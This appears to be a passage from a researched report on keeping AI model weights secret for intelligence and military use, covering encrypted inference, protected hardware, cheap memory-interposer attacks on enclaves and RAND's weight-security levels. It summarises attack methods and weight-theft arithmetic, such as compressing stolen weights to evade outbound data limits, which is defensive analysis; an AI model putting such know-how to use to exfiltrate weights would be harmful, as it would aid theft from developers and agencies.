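By a standard formula that Fan and colleagues cite, a polynomial of degree h(C/τ)^(1/s) is accurate enough, where h is half the width of the range, τ is the largest error allowed, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the width of the range therefore doubles this degree. Language models need a wide range because a few of their intermediate values are far larger than the rest. Fan and colleagues borrow two techniques to limit these values. They put a fixed opening before every prompt, which absorbs one kind of extreme value, and they rotate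 the data mathematically so that a large value in one position spreads over many.

### IARPA's software and DARPA's chips

A programmer who wants to run a model this way has to choose the polynomials, plan the multiplications and decide when to bootstrap. IARPA paid for a project called RAMPARTS to test whether software could do most of this work. Machi reported in *IARPA program seeks more efficient data security* that the $1 million contract dates from July 2016 and went to Galois, a research company in Portland, Oregon, working with the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Route Fifty's *Computing with encrypted data* (2017) describes it as a one-year effort. Galois said the aim was to assess the feasibility of a future IARPA programme in the area. *Ramparts* (Archer, Calderón Trilla and colleagues, 2019) presents the resulting system, which lets people write encrypted programs in the programming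 language Julia much as they would write ordinary ones.

A much larger programme, HECTOR (Homomorphic Encryption Computing Techniques with Overhead Reduction), followed. Heiligman (2017), in *HECTOR Proposers’ Day Brief*, told potential contractors that it would last five years, with one phase each for design, building and refinement. The briefing gives the example of converting a patient's temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A trusted computer encrypts 98.6, an untrusted one applies the public formula, subtracting 32 and dividing by 1.8, without seeing the number, and the trusted one decrypts the answer, 37.

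Another of Heiligman's examples addresses a problem with private search, that a phone company can't tell whom a hidden filter targets. In it, an American surveillance court issues its order as a special key that permits one specific search of a phone company's database. Further encrypted calculations check that the order matches the government's application and that the results comply with the law. In principle, outsiders could then confirm that the agency had obeyed the court without learning who the target was. But this was an illustration of what contractors might work towards. The same briefing estimated that homomorphic multiplication took about a million times as much computation as ordinary multiplication, though this was improving fast, and warned that what such systems leak is "poorly understood".

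HECTOR started in September 2019. *IARPA Announces Launch of HECTOR* (2019), a news release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists contracts for five teams, led by Galois, IBM, Northeastern University, Purdue University and Stealth Software Technologies. Stealth had built one of the search systems in the SPAR pilot. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory were to test the teams' work. Galois put its own contract at $15 million and planned to extend Julia again, adding multiparty computation and other methods. IARPA's *HECTOR* page sets out the programme's goals but gives no results, so it doesn't show how far the computing overhead fell.

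The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to solve the problem with hardware. In March 2021 it chose teams led by Duality Technologies, Galois, SRI International and Intel for a programme called DPRIVE (Data Protection in Virtual Environments). The teams were to build accelerator chips that would make homomorphic encryption nearly as fast as ordinary computing. Route Fifty's *DARPA picks teams to bring homomorphic encryption to life* quotes the programme manager, Tom Rondeau, as saying that encrypted computing was about a million times slower, and that a calculation lasting a millisecond would take weeks. These figures are inconsistent, since a million milliseconds is about 17 minutes.

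Intel showed its DPRIVE chip, Heracles, at an engineering conference in early 2026. Privacy Guides' *Intel’s Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026) cites figures from the magazine IEEE Spectrum showing that the chip ran seven key operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data* quotes the magazine's estimate that encryption makes a calculation thousands or even tens of thousands of times slower on current processors and graphics chips (GPUs).

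Heracles would cut a 10,000-fold slowdown to between about two and nine times if these speeds held for a whole program. They may well not, because a whole program also has to move huge ciphertexts in and out of memory. Large neural networks also normally run on GPUs, which are much faster at that job than the processors in Intel's comparison. Intel's public demonstration was a small task, checking an encrypted ballot in a database, which took 14 microseconds. Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* described the chip as a proof of concept that was not yet useful in practice.

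### Enveil and the Army's Project Linchpin

IARPA and DARPA funded general tools, while the Army has paid for software that hides a model from the system it runs on. The software is for Project Linchpin, which is meant to give the Army a trusted way to develop and run AI models. In July 2024, the Maryland company Enveil announced that it was one of two firms chosen through a small-business competition to supply security for the project (Enveil, 2024). The company said its ZeroReveal software would let Army users encrypt models trained on sensitive data and run them in "untrusted, lower trusted, or third-party data environments". ZeroReveal combines homomorphic encryption with secure multiparty computation.

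Enveil's chief executive, Ellison Anne Williams, told Inside Defense that the Army could, for example, take a sensitive model and "park it out on the back of that truck on a sensor platform" (*Maryland data privacy company chosen to provide secure AI capabilities for Army*, 2024). As the truck drives around, its sensor data would stream past the encrypted model. Officials said Linchpin would first support TITAN, a set of ground stations that gather intelligence for targeting, and language models on the Army's intelligence data platform.

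A hidden model makes sense on a sensor truck, which an enemy might capture, but it is hard to run there because the truck has limited power and computing equipment and its crew may need an answer within seconds. Williams's example leaves open who decrypts the alerts. If the key is at headquarters, the crew depends on a radio link that an enemy may be jamming, and if it is on the truck, the enemy may capture the key along with the model.

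All of these claims about ZeroReveal come from Enveil. Its announcement describes what the software will do, but gives no figures for speed, accuracy or model size and mentions no independent test. Enveil calls itself "deployed and operational today", but that phrase describes its whole business, not Linchpin specifically. The contract was a Phase II award for small-business research, which pays for development. Like the release of Pirk, which began at the NSA, the award is good evidence that the government was interested, but not that anyone used the software in the field.

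### What it costs to run a large language model

Language models of the kind the Army mentioned are far larger than a classifier for launchers. They generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network.

Most of the recent systems hide only the input. Fan and colleagues built Themis, in which the host holds the weights of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, in readable form and works on an encrypted prompt. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, also run Llama 3 under encryption, and save time by storing intermediate results from earlier tokens. Belfort, a start-up in San Francisco and Leuven, released a public demonstration called Bel-0 on November 30, 2026. Belfort's chief executive, De Poorter (2026), describes Bel-0 in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* as the first large language model to run entirely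 on encrypted data.

An older system called PUMA hides both the input and the model with secure multiparty computation, assuming its three parties follow the rules and don't collude. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to secure AI services, credits PUMA with the first test of this kind on a model with 7 billion weights.

Masking is a quicker method. A trusted computer disguises the numbers, an untrusted one does most of the multiplication, and the trusted one removes the disguise. Suppose the untrusted computer holds the launcher classifier's weights, 2, −1 and 3, and the measurements to be hidden are 1, 2 and 2. The trusted computer adds the random numbers 5, 1 and 4 to the measurements and sends 6, 3 and 6. The untrusted computer returns (2 × 6) − 3 + (3 × 6) = 27. The random numbers contribute (2 × 5) − 1 + (3 × 4) = 21 of that, so the trusted computer subtracts 21, adds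 the offset of −4 and gets the score, 2.

This saves nothing if finding the 21 takes as much work as the original calculation. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by building each mask from a small number of pieces that it has already multiplied by the weights. The system hides the input but needs the weights in readable form.

MOSAIC, another masking system from 2026, also hides the model from the untrusted machines. According to Merbaum and colleagues, it uses three untrusted GPUs alongside a trusted one, adds noise to the results and cannot check that the untrusted GPUs did the work correctly. MOSAIC is the closest of these systems to what an intelligence service wants, since it runs a large model at a usable speed and hides both the model and the data. But it requires a GPU that the service trusts, with a fast connection to the others.

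| System | Model | Hidden from the host | Reported speed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 7 billion weights | Model and input | About 5 minutes per token | *From Models to Services* |
| Cachemir | Llama 3, 8 billion | Input | Under 100 seconds per token on a GPU | Yu and colleagues |
| Themis | Llama 3, 8 billion | Input | 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100 GPU | Fan and colleagues |
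| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Input | About 2 tokens per second on eight B200 GPUs | De Poorter |
| MOSAIC | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Model and input | 43 milliseconds of the trusted GPU's time per token | Merbaum and colleagues |
| Maverick | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Input | 19 to 27 milliseconds of the trusted GPU's time per token | Merbaum and colleagues |

The speeds are not directly comparable. Themis's figure covers a whole prompt and Cachemir's a single token of the answer, Bel-0 runs on eight newer GPUs, and Maverick's figure leaves out the time spent preparing masks. Still, homomorphic encryption is getting faster. A version of THOR, a system from 2025, took 1,651.9 seconds, about four and a half times as long as Themis on the same GPU and prompt. Bel-0 is faster still, though the figure is Belfort's own and the company tells people to use Bel-0 only with test data. Before Bel-0 came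 out, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) wrote in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* that existing systems "remain far from practical deployment".

None of the three homomorphic systems hides the model, and hiding it would take more computation and memory. In Themis, most of the large multiplications combine an unencrypted weight with an encrypted value. If the weights were encrypted too, each of these multiplications would need an extra step. The 8 billion weights of Llama 3 fill about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. If encryption made them a hundred times larger, the owner would have to send 1.6 terabytes, and the host would have to read through it for each token.

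Masking avoids much of this overhead, but its security depends on how the weights are disguised. ArrowCloak disguises a model's weights before an untrusted GPU works with them. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes how to break it by exploiting a mathematical regularity that the disguise leaves in the weights. An intelligence service should probably be wary of any masking scheme that outsiders haven't spent years attacking.

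### Small models and large ones

Homomorphic encryption is good enough to use now for small models and watchlists. A linear classifier needs no bootstrapping or polynomials. For a measurement that fits in one byte, the exponent is at most 255, which takes roughly a hundredth of the work of the huge exponents in Ostrovsky and Skeith's filter. Even their old Pentium could have scored a vehicle on 1,000 measurements in about 0.3 seconds. A watchlist is even easier because its weights are all 0 or 1. With WIDESEAS, a laptop can already search for a hidden selector.

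Running small neural networks on encrypted data is also feasible. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) reports that Google's HEIR, a compiler that converts ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data, can handle four small but useful types of trained model. In *Training Machine Learning Models on Encrypted Data*, Marques, Sá and colleagues (2026) trained two simple kinds of model under encryption, with accuracy close to that of normal training. They list the amount of computation required, the noise and the non-linear functions as unsolved difficulties.

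Even a small model can be worth protecting. A classifier with a few thousand weights may be the only product of years spent recording a foreign radar, and the radar's owner would learn from it exactly which features to change. But encryption is worth the trouble only if the data can't easily be brought to the model, either because it is too bulky to move or because a company or an ally refuses to release it. A listening post that produces a few megabytes a day can simply send them home. The method makes most sense when the model's owner can also wait a while for the answer.

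Few of these conditions hold for a large language model. With Themis, one H100 would need about six weeks just to read 10,000 intercepted messages of 128 tokens each, at 366.4 seconds per message, and the host would have the weights in readable form throughout. Extra GPUs would cut the time, but a partner's outpost is unlikely to have a rack of them. The scheme behind Themis also depends on structured lattices, and results found by AI have recently raised doubts about them. Goldwasser (2026), a co-founder of the encryption vendor Duality, writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the newly published attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions".

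Hiding only the input may still be useful to an agency that uses an open model, because the weights are public and only its analysts' questions are secret. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that lets a user run a 70-billion-weight model on someone else's machine while storing 179 megabytes locally instead of the full 140 gigabytes. An agency that has trained a large model on its own secrets needs to hide the weights as well, and at present it can get a usable speed only by letting trusted hardware handle them.

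## Models locked to protected hardware

Even a large model runs at close to its normal speed in a trusted execution environment, which is not yet possible with homomorphic encryption. The drawback of a trusted execution environment is that the weights are readable inside a machine that someone else may own or capture.

Suppose an agency wants to run a model with 70 billion weights on a server it rents from a cloud company. An attacker may control everything on that server except the protected part of the chip. The agency has to be sure that the protected part is genuine and send it the model's decryption key without the attacker seeing the key.

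### How the key reaches the chip

The agency encrypts the weights at its own site and gives the cloud company the encrypted 140-gigabyte file to store. The key stays on a key server that the agency controls.

When the rented server starts up the protected part, the chip measures the software loaded there. A measurement is a kind of fingerprint, which the chip calculates from the software using a public formula. In a toy version, the chip keeps a running total that starts at 0. For each piece of software, it multiplies the total by 10, adds a number that stands for the piece, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the start-up code is 12, the operating system 45 and the program that runs the model 30, the totals are 12, 68 and 31. If someone alters the operating system so that its number is 46, the totals become 12, 69 and 41, and the agency, which expected 31, can tell that the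 software has changed. An attacker could easily find altered software that also ends at 31 in this toy version. Real measurements are hundreds of bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find altered software that produces the same measurement.

The chip then has to prove its measurement to a key server that may be thousands of miles away:

1. The key server sends the chip a random number.
2. The protected software creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private.
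3. The chip signs an attestation that contains the measurement, the random number and the new public key.
4. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement is on the agency's approved list and that the random number is the one it has just sent. The last check rules out a recording of an old attestation.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the model's key with the new public key and sends it.
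6. The protected software recovers the model's key and decrypts the weights.

The cloud company carries all these messages but can't read the model's key, because the private key never leaves the protected part.

An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program has a debugging command that copies its memory to a file, the attestation will still pass and the weights can still leak. The agency therefore has to study the code it approves, which is easier when there is less of it. The agency can also revoke access later by having the key server refuse to release the key the next time the rented machine restarts, but this doesn't protect weights that somebody has already copied.

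### Protected graphics processors

Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover the GPUs as well as the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes such a setup on a server with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Intel's TDX technology protects a whole virtual machine on the processor. The GPUs start in a confidential mode and encrypt the data they exchange with the processor and with one another. The processor and the GPUs produce separate attestations, and whoever releases the key has to check both. Such equipment is becoming easier to rent. In April 2026, Nvidia announced a preview of the first protected Blackwell GPUs in a public cloud, on Google Cloud.

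Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) say in *CLOAKLM* that the weights are not encrypted in the GPU's own memory, because decrypting them for every pass through the model would be too slow. The GPU does stop unauthorised programs from reading that memory. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted there as well, but they took the security for granted and tested only the speed.

They ran the same work on the same machine with the protection on and off:

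| Work | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Running a language model, software tuned for protection | 1 | Under 1% |
| Running a language model, standard software | 1 | 35 to 39% |
| Running a model with 229 billion weights | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model | 8 | About 3% |
| Training a model | 8 | 10 to 13% |

Protection adds almost no time to the multiplications themselves. The delay comes from sending commands from the processor to the GPU across an encrypted boundary. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on, and a model may need a couple of hundred commands to produce one token. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it when the software sent the commands one at a time. When the software recorded the whole sequence once and had the GPU replay it, the ratio fell to 1.04.

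Traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, which is why eight GPUs lose more performance than four. With the 229-billion-weight model, four GPUs also did 94% as much work as eight, so an agency might do better with the smaller set. A model that stays in use has to be loaded only once, and at the measured speed of about 10 gigabytes a second, the 140-gigabyte model would take around 14 seconds to reach the GPU. An agency that keeps switching between specialised models would have to wait for each one to load, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which unprotected machines swapped models faster.

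Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. They did not time start-up or attestation. Jain and colleagues cite older measurements of 10 to 20% overhead.

### Devices that have to work offline

A computer on a drone or at a forward base may have no connection to a key server when it starts up, so one solution is to build the key into the device. Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, did this on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and similar machines. Its Arm processor is divided into a normal world, which runs Linux, and a secure world with separate memory. The model's owner burns a master key into one-time fuses that only the secure world can read. When the device starts, each stage of the start-up software checks the signature of the next, beginning with code that nobody can change. The normal world then passes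 the encrypted model to the secure world, which derives the decryption key from the master key, checks the model's signature and runs the model.

The researchers tested an image-recognition model, MobileNetV2, which took about 6% longer to run in the secure world than with the same software unprotected under Linux. That software lets developers move a model into the secure world without rewriting it, but it is slow. An ordinary Linux version of the model took about half as long as the protected one. The system also can't use the Jetson's GPU or more than one processor thread, and a directly ported version of the model, at 14.9 mebibytes, was too big for the secure world to load. The system can therefore protect a small classifier on a drone but not a language model.

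An agency could instead load the key just before take-off and keep it only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. To get the key, a captor would then have to reach the drone while it was still running. But a drone that restarted in mid-air could not use its model unless it could get the key again by radio.

A tamper-resistant module typically surrounds the key with sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires, and erases the key if a wire breaks or the voltage changes abnormally. A circuit can wipe a 32-byte key almost instantly, while overwriting a 140-gigabyte model at 5 gigabytes a second would take 28 seconds. But a running machine also holds decrypted weights, so it has to cut its own power after tampering. The sensors need careful tuning because a rough landing or a very cold night could set them off and leave a unit without its model.

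Some commercial products already use parts of this approach. Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, offers a server that runs Google's Gemini model without an internet connection. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026) that the model exists only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Tampering shuts the server down and leaves a marker, and the machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. In the article, Driggers doesn't explain how an offline server gets its model back after a power cut, which a forward base would need to know.

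Google also makes a portable server for use in the field. Small hardware keys unlock its disks, according to Google Cloud's *Boot disk encryption*, and Google ships three or more of them separately from the server. The crew leaves the keys plugged in while the server is in use and removes them before moving it. A thief who steals the server in transit gets only encrypted disks, but soldiers who overrun the base before anyone removes the keys can read everything on them.

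### Cheap attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on protected hardware. Processors keep most of their data in separate memory modules, so protected processors encrypt it before sending it there. All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and can monitor or redirect the traffic.

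| Attack | Equipment cost | Type of memory | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 (newer) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's GPU protection indirectly |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts up, then a switch makes it redirect requests for protected memory to places the attacker controls, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. On Intel SGX, this let the researchers read and change protected data. WireTap, developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only monitors memory traffic. The researchers used it to extract the key that signs attestations, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

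Much of the same team then extended the method to newer servers. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, traces the weakness to a design compromise. Earlier Intel chips for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but it covered only 512 megabytes. To cover a terabyte, Intel moved to deterministic encryption, which also lets a database match encrypted phone numbers. Someone who works out which ciphertexts stand for which values can read a secret as the chip uses it.

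The attacker needs physical access to the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system. An outsider who sneaks into a data centre might struggle to gain that control, but the machine's owner, or an army that has captured it, would not.

Stealing an attestation key does more damage than stealing one machine's data. The agency's key server relies on the chip's signature to tell a protected machine from any other. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one, and the key server will send it the model's key. In a similar attack, Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU work without protection while the checks still passed. A dishonest cloud company could in principle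 take its time breaking one chip in private, then use the chip's key to obtain a customer's model.

### What the makers' exclusion means

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not list them as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for the newer chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures. Intel does offer an integrity check on recent processors that makes it harder to redirect memory as Battering RAM does. But the TEE.fail attack only has to read memory, and Intel told its discoverers that no update could change the encryption in existing chips.

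This exclusion is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents a server worries mainly about hackers and rogue administrators, and it can rely on the data centre's guards to prevent physical tampering with the memory. An agency can do much the same in a friendly country. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers list the individual chips they know to be in secure places and release keys only to those chips. A signing key stolen from some other machine is then useless. The agency still has to trust the people who guard the building, although it hoped the hardware would make that unnecessary.

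A list of approved chips doesn't protect the model on a captured drone, because the drone's chip is on the list. The chip makers don't promise security once an enemy has the device, which is when the agency most needs it. Earlier work put the cost of the attack equipment at about $170,000, and cutting it to $1,000 brings the attack within reach of hobbyists. The lower cost matters less for a captured drone, because a state that wanted to read a rival's targeting model could always have afforded the higher figure. It also has laboratories, plenty of time and perhaps several captured drones to practise on.

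The 2025 interposers fit the memory sockets of servers, while small devices usually have their memory soldered to the board. Soldered memory makes the attack harder, but a state laboratory can presumably manage it. Vandenberghe and colleagues exclude invasive physical attacks from their security claims for the Jetson system, naming TEE.fail and Battering RAM as examples. VentureBeat, by contrast, wrote that even physical possession of the Gemini server gives no access to the model. That claim goes well beyond what Intel and AMD promise for their processors, and the article mentions no test by a well-equipped laboratory. The shutdown mechanism may stop a thief, but an agency shouldn't assume it would stop a foreign intelligence service.

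Losing a model is also harder to recover from than losing a radio key. If an enemy captures a radio, the army can change the keys in all the others. But if every drone carries the same model, the enemy needs to extract the weights from only one, even if each drone has its own encryption key. It is probably safest to assume that protected hardware delays a capable state by days or months. An agency that accepts this would send out small models trained for one job, keep its best model at home and have a replacement model ready for when a drone goes missing.

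### CloakLM: shuffling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed CloakLM to make a stolen copy of a GPU's memory harder to use. It adds about 300 lines of code and is meant to protect against attackers who can copy the memory or listen to the link between processor and GPU, but who don't control the software that runs the model.

Such software normally loads a model's layers in order into neighbouring 2-megabyte blocks of memory, so someone who copies the memory can read the model more or less from beginning to end. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the blocks. The software keeps a map of where everything is, so the model works as before, and it can reshuffle the blocks from time to time. CloakLM also fills the link with meaningless traffic, which leaves less room for copying data out. In the team's tests, copying 48 gigabytes took more than 8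 minutes, up from about 45 seconds.

To test the shuffling, the researchers copied a GPU's memory and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the rebuilt model gave a known correct answer. They could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in that time with it. They also simulated an attack on the link against a small two-category classifier. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing. CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers, but it added about 9 seconds to the time needed to load a model with 8 billion weights, and each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU.

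The 64-megabyte result is weaker than it sounds. A model of that size fills 32 blocks, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, too many to try. But an attacker who found a way to tell whether one block follows another would have only 32 × 31 = 992 pairs to check. The numbers inside each block remain readable and may well contain enough of a pattern for such a test. An agency that had built its model by giving a public one some extra training would be more exposed, because the attacker could probably place each block by comparing it with the public original.

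Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They also exclude attackers who have taken over the host computer, who could read the map. CloakLM may therefore be useful extra protection for a rented server, where the likely thief is another user on the network or a technician with a probe. It offers little protection for a captured device if the captor can take control of the operating system.

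### Hardware built only to hold weights

A more ambitious answer is to design a machine for this purpose from the start. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, proposes a secure weight module. The module would store a model's weights and do all the model's calculations inside one sealed, tamper-resistant box.

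Today's protected servers depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. Its owner would write the weights once into dedicated storage, and fixed circuits would carry them from there to the arithmetic units. Inputs and answers would be kept in a separate area of memory that the weights could not reach. A monitor on the chip would check that the chip performed only permitted operations, and the module would erase its secrets if it detected an intrusion. Because the design is so limited, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that certain kinds of leak can't happen, which is infeasible for a commercial GPU with billions of transistors.

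Banks and governments already protect cryptographic keys in a similar way. A hardware security module holds a key in a tamper-resistant case and uses it to encrypt or sign data without ever releasing it. Its circuits are fairly simple, but a secure weight module would need the equivalent of a full GPU, with all its heat, inside a sealed case.

The secure weight module is still a proposal. The agenda describes separate projects for the chip, the case, the key management and an interface that limits what the answers reveal. A complete module is probably several years from production, according to the agenda. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance that could stop a major state would alone take 18 months to 4 years to develop. The agenda suggests that the finished module should slow a model by less than 10%. It does not settle who would hold the keys. The manufacturer holds them by default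 in today's protected chips, and an intelligence service may not want to depend on a company in that way.

A sealed module would still have to answer queries, so sealing it would not by itself prevent model extraction. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely words, adding noise to the results and watching for suspicious patterns of queries, but they call the problem unsolved. A captor may not need a copy of the model, because it could test camouflage against a working captured drone. The agency could prevent such testing only if the drone erased its key on capture or needed a new key for every flight.

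## Preventing theft of model weights: RAND's five security levels

Tamper-resistant hardware protects only the copy of a model stored inside it. Intelligence services increasingly rely on models trained by companies, and each company keeps its own copies of the weights, usually on servers that handle public queries. A foreign intelligence service could steal any of those copies. The companies' security therefore matters to the intelligence services that use their models, although those services don't control it.

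Discussion of weight theft still largely follows a framework from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each pairing a class of attacker with the measures that should stop it. The levels cover only theft of weights, not sabotage of a model or misuse by its ordinary customers. When RAND published the framework, AI companies had already promised to match their security to the dangers of their models, but their policies contained no concrete plans for doing so.

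### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They then listed 38 ways to steal weights. They included an attack if they found evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

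The 38 attacks fall into nine categories. Four are fairly ordinary hacking: running malicious code, stealing passwords, breaking access controls, and bypassing them, for instance by finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. Two more are attacks through suppliers and attacks on the AI system itself, such as model extraction. The seventh covers eavesdropping and getting malware into air-gapped networks. The eighth is physical access, which ranges from planting a device to an armed break-in. The ninth is using people, by bribing or blackmailing them or getting them hired. Some attacks are cheap, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

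The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming a company with only basic security. A defence belongs to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack it prevents. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them. The scores describe a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. An attack with a 5% chance of success has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts.

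| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and off personal devices, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorists and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for reaching the weights, two independent layers of security |
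| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations, of which they can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protected hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The upper levels are based on informed judgement, and nobody has tested them as a whole. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about how to stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best operation. RAND says a system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attacker, but for SL5 that claim only has to be plausible.

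### What the highest level demands

At SL5, a company stores its weights on a network with no outside connection, apart from the copies that are answering customers. Even approved staff can't take large amounts of data out of the room. The time a model takes to answer can reveal something about it, so every answer takes the same amount of time. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. It keeps no backup method for recovering a lost decryption key, because a thief could use it too. Engineers may not plug in an outside device, even to fix an urgent fault that has stopped the model.

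RAND also recommends that companies keep few copies of the weights, store them on closely monitored systems, and give few people access to them. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some said that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Most researchers need to use a model but very few need to copy it, so better software can ease the conflict by allowing use without copying.

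In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and said nobody could yet defend an internet-connected model against the most capable states. Some of the missing measures might take five years. The experts overwhelmingly valued confidential computing, which means running models in trusted execution environments. But the copies of the weights in daily use remain the weak point of SL5. RAND suggested specialised sealed hardware for them, and that idea has since developed into the secure weight module.

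An intelligence agency can come closer to SL5 than a company can. Its analysts are few, have clearances and already work on isolated networks. But if the agency uses a commercial model, a thief can steal the company's copy instead.

### Limits on outgoing data

Large models are slow to steal over a network. A trillion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each take up 2,000 gigabytes, while a page of text takes up about three kilobytes. A company can therefore slow theft by limiting its outgoing connection to roughly what its customers' answers need. If hardware enforces the limit, it holds even when an attacker controls all the software.

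If the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used all of it would need 2,000 / 10 = 200 days to send out the model. The delay is useful only if somebody notices the theft. If the company has a 1% chance of detecting it each day, the chance of detecting it within 200 days is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

But a thief can shrink the model first. Companies often compress models to a half or a quarter of their size to run them more cheaply. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief can go much further, because the compressed version doesn't have to work until the thief has repaired it with extra training. They estimate that a thief could compress a model 16 to 100 times, and use 32 times to calculate how long a theft would take.

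| Compression | Size (gigabytes) | Days at 10 gigabytes a day | Chance of detection at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 200 | 87% |
| 4 times | 500 | 50 | 39% |
| 16 times | 125 | 12.5 | 12% |
| 32 times | 62.5 | 6.25 | 6% |
| 100 times | 20 | 2 | 2% |

The 1% is only an illustration. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1%, and at that rate even the uncompressed theft would go undetected 82% of the time.

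The evidence for the larger ratios is thin. In the study's best result, a model with 1.5 billion weights was compressed about 14 times, to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair training, it scored 54.9% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 56.5%. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 11 times compression, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The figure of 100 times is based on how closely compressed weights matched the originals in a larger model, which the researchers did not fully test. A company should probably plan for compression of 16 times and treat 100 times as a warning.

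If the thief compressed the weights 16-fold, the company would have to cut its limit to 625 megabytes a day for the theft to still take 200 days. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes, so 625 megabytes would serve about 21,000 people. They also assume a public service with 100 million daily users, whose text alone would total 3,000 gigabytes a day, more than the size of the whole model. The company could divide the traffic among 300 sites with a limit of 10 gigabytes a day each, but it would then have to guard 300 copies of the weights, and RAND wants as few copies as possible.

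RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits, and both sides seem to have had a point, because a limit protects an agency's model far more than it protects a huge public service's. Five thousand analysts who each read ten pages a day need a total of 150 megabytes a day. At that rate, transferring the uncompressed model out of the agency would take more than 36 years, and even a model compressed 100 times would take over four months.

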